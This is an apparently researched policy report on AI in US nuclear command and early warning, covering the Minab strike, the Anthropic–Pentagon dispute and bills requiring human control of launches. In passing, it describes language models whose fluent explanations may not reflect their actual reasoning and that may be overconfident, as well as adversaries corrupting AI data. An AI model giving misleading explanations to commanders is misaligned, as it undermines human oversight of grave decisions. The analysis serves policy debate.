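Higgins worries that nobody can observe how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so a false conclusion may look accurate. Getto would require a human-readable explanation before anyone could act on a recommendation. Today's language models readily produce explanations, but it is hard to know whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. A fluent but wrong explanation might make a commander trust the system more.

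To counter automation bias, Higgins wants decision-makers to stay engaged and have tools to evaluate AI's analysis. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having an overseer does not ensure reliable oversight, and that long use of automated systems erodes the critical thinking an overseer needs. Their position paper is about AI agents in general, so it is only indirect evidence about missile warning. Higgins also recommends that warning systems be able to work without AI. The paper gives some support to this recommendation, because crews would have to maintain the skills to run the systems without AI.

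Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify their cognitive blind spots. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, a September 2026 editorial from the Arms Control Association, raises the possibility that commanders under pressure could receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options."

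Higgins estimates that launch on warning could leave less than 20 minutes for a decision, though analysts usually give the president less than ten. He wants AI to create more time for decisions, not rush them. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) likewise argues that AI in early warning could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it extends decision time. By contrast, General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making," while keeping it subordinate to human authority.

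These aims can be compatible, since faster analysis leaves more of a missile's flight time for thinking. But AI cannot shorten the wait of about ten minutes before ground radars can confirm a launch. If officials come to trust a fast AI assessment of the satellite data enough to act before the radars report, they will lose their best independent check.

### The Minab school strike

Agahi and Getto both look for evidence in conventional war and cite the strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. A Bellingcat analysis identified the weapon as a US Tomahawk missile, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*.

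Their death tolls differ. Agahi gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and Getto gives over 170. The Asser Institute gives at least 175, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* gives at least 165 schoolgirls. Most of these figures are minimums, so they don't strictly contradict one another. In all the accounts, most of the dead were children.

It is fairly well established that the United States was using outdated information. The school had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence maps didn't show that it had long since become a civilian building. AI's part is much less clear:

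- The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary military assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The same article calls AI's role "unclear" and quotes officials who blamed "human error in wartime."
- Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the compound was probably on a target list that the military had compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again in the last day or two. Its sources were partly describing how such strikes normally work.
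- Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) noted in July that the Pentagon had still issued no official statement. It argues that AI may have amplified faulty intelligence without having created it.

Getto fairly writes only that the strike "may be" an example of AI misidentifying civilians. Agahi discusses it under the heading "When AI Gets It Wrong," which goes further than the evidence. The strike better supports Agahi's narrower point that the underlying intelligence needs to be verified, because an old map can mislead people and machines equally easily.

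### Support for human judgment, or no AI at all

Higgins and Agahi accept AI as an aid to human judgment. Getto wants to keep AI "entirely out" of nuclear command and control. Getto also considers the phrase "decision support" misleading, because people who must approve a thousand targets a day end up rubber-stamping them. For other military uses, Getto would accept AI under legal limits, including audits and a human in the loop for any decision to use lethal force or escalate.

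The two sides are partly talking about different technologies. Getto's case is mainly about large language models, which Getto considers overconfident and prone to escalation, whereas several of Agahi's examples are narrow tools for sorting missile tracks or spotting faulty sensors. The distinction matters because a ban aimed at chatbots could also remove a filter that prevents false alarms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025) came out of discussions with experts who wanted to better understand what AI terms mean and imply for nuclear systems.

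The scope of Getto's ban is also unclear. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from NC3, the means of exercising it. A ban limited to nuclear command and control could still allow AI in early warning, while a ban across NC3 would be far harder to carry out because the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems.

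Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, takes a position between the two. He sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design and weapon safety, and he accepts that it could improve early warning. But he considers today's language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, and he thinks some uses may need to be banned outright. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), also sees opportunities, such as in planning and predictive maintenance, as long as people keep control of critical decisions. Neither supports a complete ban, and both are more selective about uses than Higgins or Agahi.

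Shanahan's main worry is that even if a government kept AI out of its nuclear systems, the intelligence, surveillance and conventional military systems that feed them would still use it, and leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading. This is a problem for everyone in this debate. The report about the Chinese ship shows how it could happen. Getto's nuclear ban would not have stopped it, and Higgins's independent checks work only if someone knows there is something to check. Shanahan would require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear planning.

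By September 2026, Shanahan (2026) was warning in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* that the greatest risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from AI having direct authority over weapons. In *Reflections on My Fall Internship*, Agahi (2026) drew almost the same lesson from a briefing in the first days of the internship, quite possibly the event where Shanahan spoke.

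### Questions the specialists add

The specialists also cover problems that the Center's publications barely touch, such as the safety of retaliatory forces. Shanahan argues that if AI helped a country track an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, the enemy might lose confidence that it could strike back, and both sides would have more reason to shoot first in a crisis. This could happen even if neither country put any AI in its own warning system. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also examines second-strike forces and AI-enabled conventional weapons alongside NC3.

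Another risk is deliberate interference. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that an adversary could corrupt the data an AI system uses or find new openings for a cyberattack. It also objects to the Pentagon's plan to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems, because a country might mistake an attack on the conventional part for an attack on its nuclear forces.

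Higgins wants reliable tools and active human control but doesn't say how reliable a tool must be before the military uses it. The government may not have an answer either. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) found no known agreed US guidance or metrics for assessing where to use AI in NC3 or comparing it with non-AI changes. It also found no agreed understanding of what the nuclear powers' promises of human control mean in practice. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards."

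## Bills to keep a human in nuclear launch decisions

Members of Congress have been trying since 2023 to write human control of nuclear launches into law. Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck and Senator Ed Markey made the first attempt with the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Buck was the only Republican of the four. Lieu and Markey also sponsor the bill that would give Congress the decision on first use.

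### The 2023 Act

The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), as recorded in AGORA, would have barred the government from spending money to use an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for one, unless the system was under "meaningful human control." Such a ban has more force than a statement of principle because officials who spend money against it break federal law.

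The bill defines meaningful human control as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. Letting a person only approve or reject a strike that a machine had planned would arguably not meet this standard. The bill uses the Pentagon's definition of an "autonomous weapons system", which is a weapons system that, once active, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Software that only detects missiles doesn't fit that definition, so the bill would not have affected early warning.

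The House version (H.R. 2894) attracted 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors, according to a bill tracker from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). AIP lists three cosponsors for the Senate version (S. 1394), none of them Republican. The Senate sent its version to the Armed Services Committee on May 1, 2023, and took no further action on it before it died with that Congress on January 3, 2025, according to BillTrack50's record (2023). The House version got no further. The sponsors do not appear to have reintroduced the bill, and Buck left Congress in March 2024.

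ExecutiveGov reported that the bill was meant to make existing policy into law. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration had promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, had recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only people can authorize nuclear use and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

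The 2022 review is broader than the bill, because "informing" a decision includes early warning and the president's briefing. Even if the bill had passed, the policy on informing decisions would still have depended on who was president.

John Tierney endorsed the bill on May 3, 2023, in a statement from the Council for a Livable World, which, unlike the Center, can lobby freely. He called it "just one more necessary step" in safeguarding the arsenal. Tierney also credited the commission with recommending a human in the loop "at all stages of the nuclear launch process." This overstates the recommendation, which concerned only who authorizes nuclear use. The Center does not appear to have issued its own statement.

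### Promises and a statement of policy

In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Getto writes in the guest post on the Center's blog that the Trump administration rolled this back, but that looks wrong about US policy. In May 2026 the administration told a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. This restated US policy in almost the same words as Biden's 2022 review, though it did not renew the joint statement with Xi.

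Congress addressed the subject a month after the Biden–Xi statement, in section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal 2025. The text, in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." The safeguards it names are the functioning of weapons, the checking of orders from command authorities and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. It also supports using AI in early warning networks and in planning.

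Section 1638 is the only one of these texts that Congress has enacted. Its operative word is "should," and it has no penalty or funding limit, so it does not prohibit anything. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) overstates the section by citing it as an example of laws and agreements "prohibiting fully autonomous nuclear decisions."

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

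The 2026 bills came out of a dispute over AI safeguards that did not concern nuclear weapons. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented.

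Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on March 17. It would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI in both disputed areas and ban it "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon." The defense secretary could waive the limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not the nuclear ban.

Slotkin's one-page summary, the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), describes something slightly different. It argues that the decision to launch should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines." The bill, however, covers execution, which comes after the decision. Read literally, it would not stop a president from letting an AI system decide as long as human crews carried out the launch. Slotkin surely doesn't intend that, but the text would need another few words to rule it out. (The Center, which wants to end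 sole authority, would presumably not have chosen the word "solely" either.)

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, from June 2, would also ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, with no waiver. But another part of the bill lists the same nuclear uses among "high-consequence" applications that a senior official could approve after testing. A final version would have to specify whether the Pentagon may use AI in these ways with permission or not at all.

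The targeting ban is the most contentious part of the nuclear language, because AI could help planners compare thousands of possible targets long before any crisis. Section 1638 encourages this use, on the grounds that more efficient planning could reduce collateral damage. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) predicts that the bill as a whole will conflict with the military's wish for speed, since engineers expect targeting systems to grow from handling 400 targets to 5,000. That problem applies to conventional war, but nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance, as AI Frontiers points out, so a nuclear targeting ban would slow the military much less.

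### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the version that got furthest, on June 8. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), which announced the bill, cited the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist" AI companies that insisted on safeguards. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* directs the Pentagon to use AI as much as practicable, with human oversight, but bans its use "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon," except as another statute may provide.

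Two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its NDAA for fiscal 2027, with language that largely follows the Coons–Reed bill. The ban covers any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon," but not targeting. The Republican majority accepted the language into the base text, which is a better sign of broad support than anything the 2023 Act achieved. Even so, Gillibrand and Slotkin were among the nine Democrats who voted against the whole defense bill in committee.

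Liang reports that the House version tells the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and military AI but leaves more of the content to the Pentagon. President Trump had already ordered a rewrite of that directive on June 5.

The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats opposed it because of the war with Iran. The House also arranged to attach a disputed voter ID bill before sending it to the Senate. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before, when a motion to end debate on taking it up got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows further attempts to bring up the Senate bill through July 27, but no passage.

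The defense bill had apparently not become law by the start of December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, an undated summary of a spending bill, cites it by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, and the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists no compromise between the two chambers. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, often in December, so this one may yet pass, but it is harder to guess whether the AI language would stay in it. Any bill that has not become law by January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends, will expire, including the separate bills.

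Neither the Center nor the Council appears to have taken a position on any of the 2026 AI texts. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026) of the Senate bill, from July 9, includes details such as a briefing on reopening nuclear facilities at an air base in North Dakota, but omits the ban on AI in launch decisions. The Council might find it awkward to praise a defense bill that also authorizes two new theater-range nuclear weapons, but it could still have endorsed Slotkin's bill or Gillibrand's, as it did the 2023 Act.

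### The texts compared

| Text | Steps covered | Legal force | Waiver or exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Informing and executing the president's decision | Executive policy | None stated |
| 2023 Act | Launching, and selecting or engaging targets, with an autonomous weapons system | Spending ban, died in committee | None, if under meaningful human control |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise | None stated |
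| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 NDAA | Weapon functions, checking of orders, execution | Enacted, but only as policy | None |
| Slotkin bill, 2026 | Executing a launch or detonation | Binding ban if enacted | None for nuclear use |
| Gillibrand bill, 2026 | Selecting targets, executing a launch or detonation | Binding ban if enacted | None for nuclear use |
| Coons–Reed bill, 2026 | The decision to initiate a launch | Binding ban if enacted | Where another statute provides |
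| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 NDAA | The decision to initiate a launch or detonation | Binding ban if enacted | None that Liang reports |

### A false alarm with a human in the loop

Suppose an AI system reading satellite data wrongly reports, with high confidence, that hundreds of missiles are heading for the United States. Officers pass the report on, the president picks a strike from the book of prepared options, and crews launch within minutes.

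The 2023 Act would not have prevented this launch, because the warning system is not an autonomous weapons system and a person chose the targets and the time. Slotkin's ban doesn't apply either, because no AI took part in executing the launch. Section 1638 calls for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision, and the crews took those actions.

Gillibrand's ban would matter only if AI had helped choose the targets in the book, which has nothing to do with the false alarm. Other parts of her bill are more relevant. If the defense secretary had designated the warning system as high-consequence, the Pentagon would have had to test it realistically and train its operators before using it, and to have a fallback in case it failed. The system could still have passed every test and later made an error. The bill's list of uses that must get this treatment also doesn't name early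 warning, so much would depend on the secretary.

The Coons–Reed wording is the hardest to interpret. One could argue that the Pentagon used AI "for the decision" to launch, since the alarm was the reason for the launch. On that reading, the ban would cover most AI in early warning. But the same bill directs the Pentagon to use AI as widely as practicable, and section 1638 already encourages its use in early warning, so the Pentagon's lawyers would almost certainly say that the ban applies only when AI makes the decision. The bill's testing rules might not cover early-warning AI either, because they exempt autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems." The Senate committee's ban uses nearly the same words and has the same ambiguity.

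So none of the proposed bans would clearly forbid this launch. The 2022 review might forbid it if no analyst had checked the alarm, because the review requires a person in the loop for actions critical to informing the president. But an analyst who glanced at the screen and agreed would probably meet that requirement, and automation bias makes such a quick agreement quite likely. The review is also only policy, so a president can change it without Congress.

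Shanahan describes nuclear use as the end of a process involving many interdependent systems, which helps explain the gap. The bans apply near the end of that process, but the mistake in this case comes at the beginning. Of the bills, Lieu and Markey's first-use bill would most directly forbid the launch if read literally, and it doesn't mention AI.

Some less prominent parts of the Senate committee's NDAA might do more about false alarms than its ban does. They would create a repository of AI failures and near misses and require the Pentagon to study how AI affects its users' skills. The bill would also give new duties to the Pentagon's operational testing office, though the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

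### The case against legislating

US policy already requires a human in the loop, which is the simplest objection to these bills. The 2023 sponsors answered that they wanted to protect nuclear command from "any future change in policy," as IFLScience reported. The policy has so far stayed in place under a new president, but Hegseth's January order showed how quickly the Pentagon can revise its rules on AI. A law would be harder to undo, which is a good reason to pass a ban, although the bills mostly leave out the part of the policy that most needs protecting, on informing the president.

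An article in AI Frontiers objects that no leader would hand over the most important decision of their life to a machine, and that authoritarian leaders would be even less willing than elected ones. In China, one man holds the authority to launch. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions. It argues that governments should worry instead about arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that leave less time to think. Hypersonic glide weapons, for instance, could cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10 minutes.

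The sponsors reply mostly on principle. Slotkin argues in her summary that some decisions must remain human "regardless of the merits" of AI, and Markey said in 2023 that people must stay in the loop for decisions to use deadly force, "especially for our most dangerous weapons." Neither point shows that anyone is likely to automate a launch. A somewhat better argument for their side is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s to send launch orders if nuclear strikes had cut off the leadership. A crew in a bunker apparently still had to act, but the system shows that leaders who fear dying in a first strike may give up more control than AI Frontiers expects.

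Still, the objection correctly identifies the larger risk. Banning something few leaders want has little downside, which is a reason to do it. But Congress might then consider the problem solved, even though the law would still allow the false-alarm scenario above.

The United States also could not check whether its rivals followed the same rule. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell what software a command post is running. The Arms Control Association notes that all five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made some promise of human control but are not discussing how to enforce it. Russia has objected to using "meaningful human control," the 2023 Act's standard, in international agreements because the phrase has no clear definition in international law.

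Reed answers that the first step is to formalize international norms, with the United States setting an example. Coons and Reed (2026) also accept in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* that China and Russia are adopting military AI at an accelerating pace, and argue that "speed must be matched with care." Verification may not matter much for the launch decision itself. If Russia automated its launches, it is hard to see what an American president would gain by doing the same, since US submarines could survive an attack and wait for a human order. Gillibrand's targeting ban is harder to defend on these grounds, because a rival that used AI to find mobile missiles or plan strikes might gain a real advantage.
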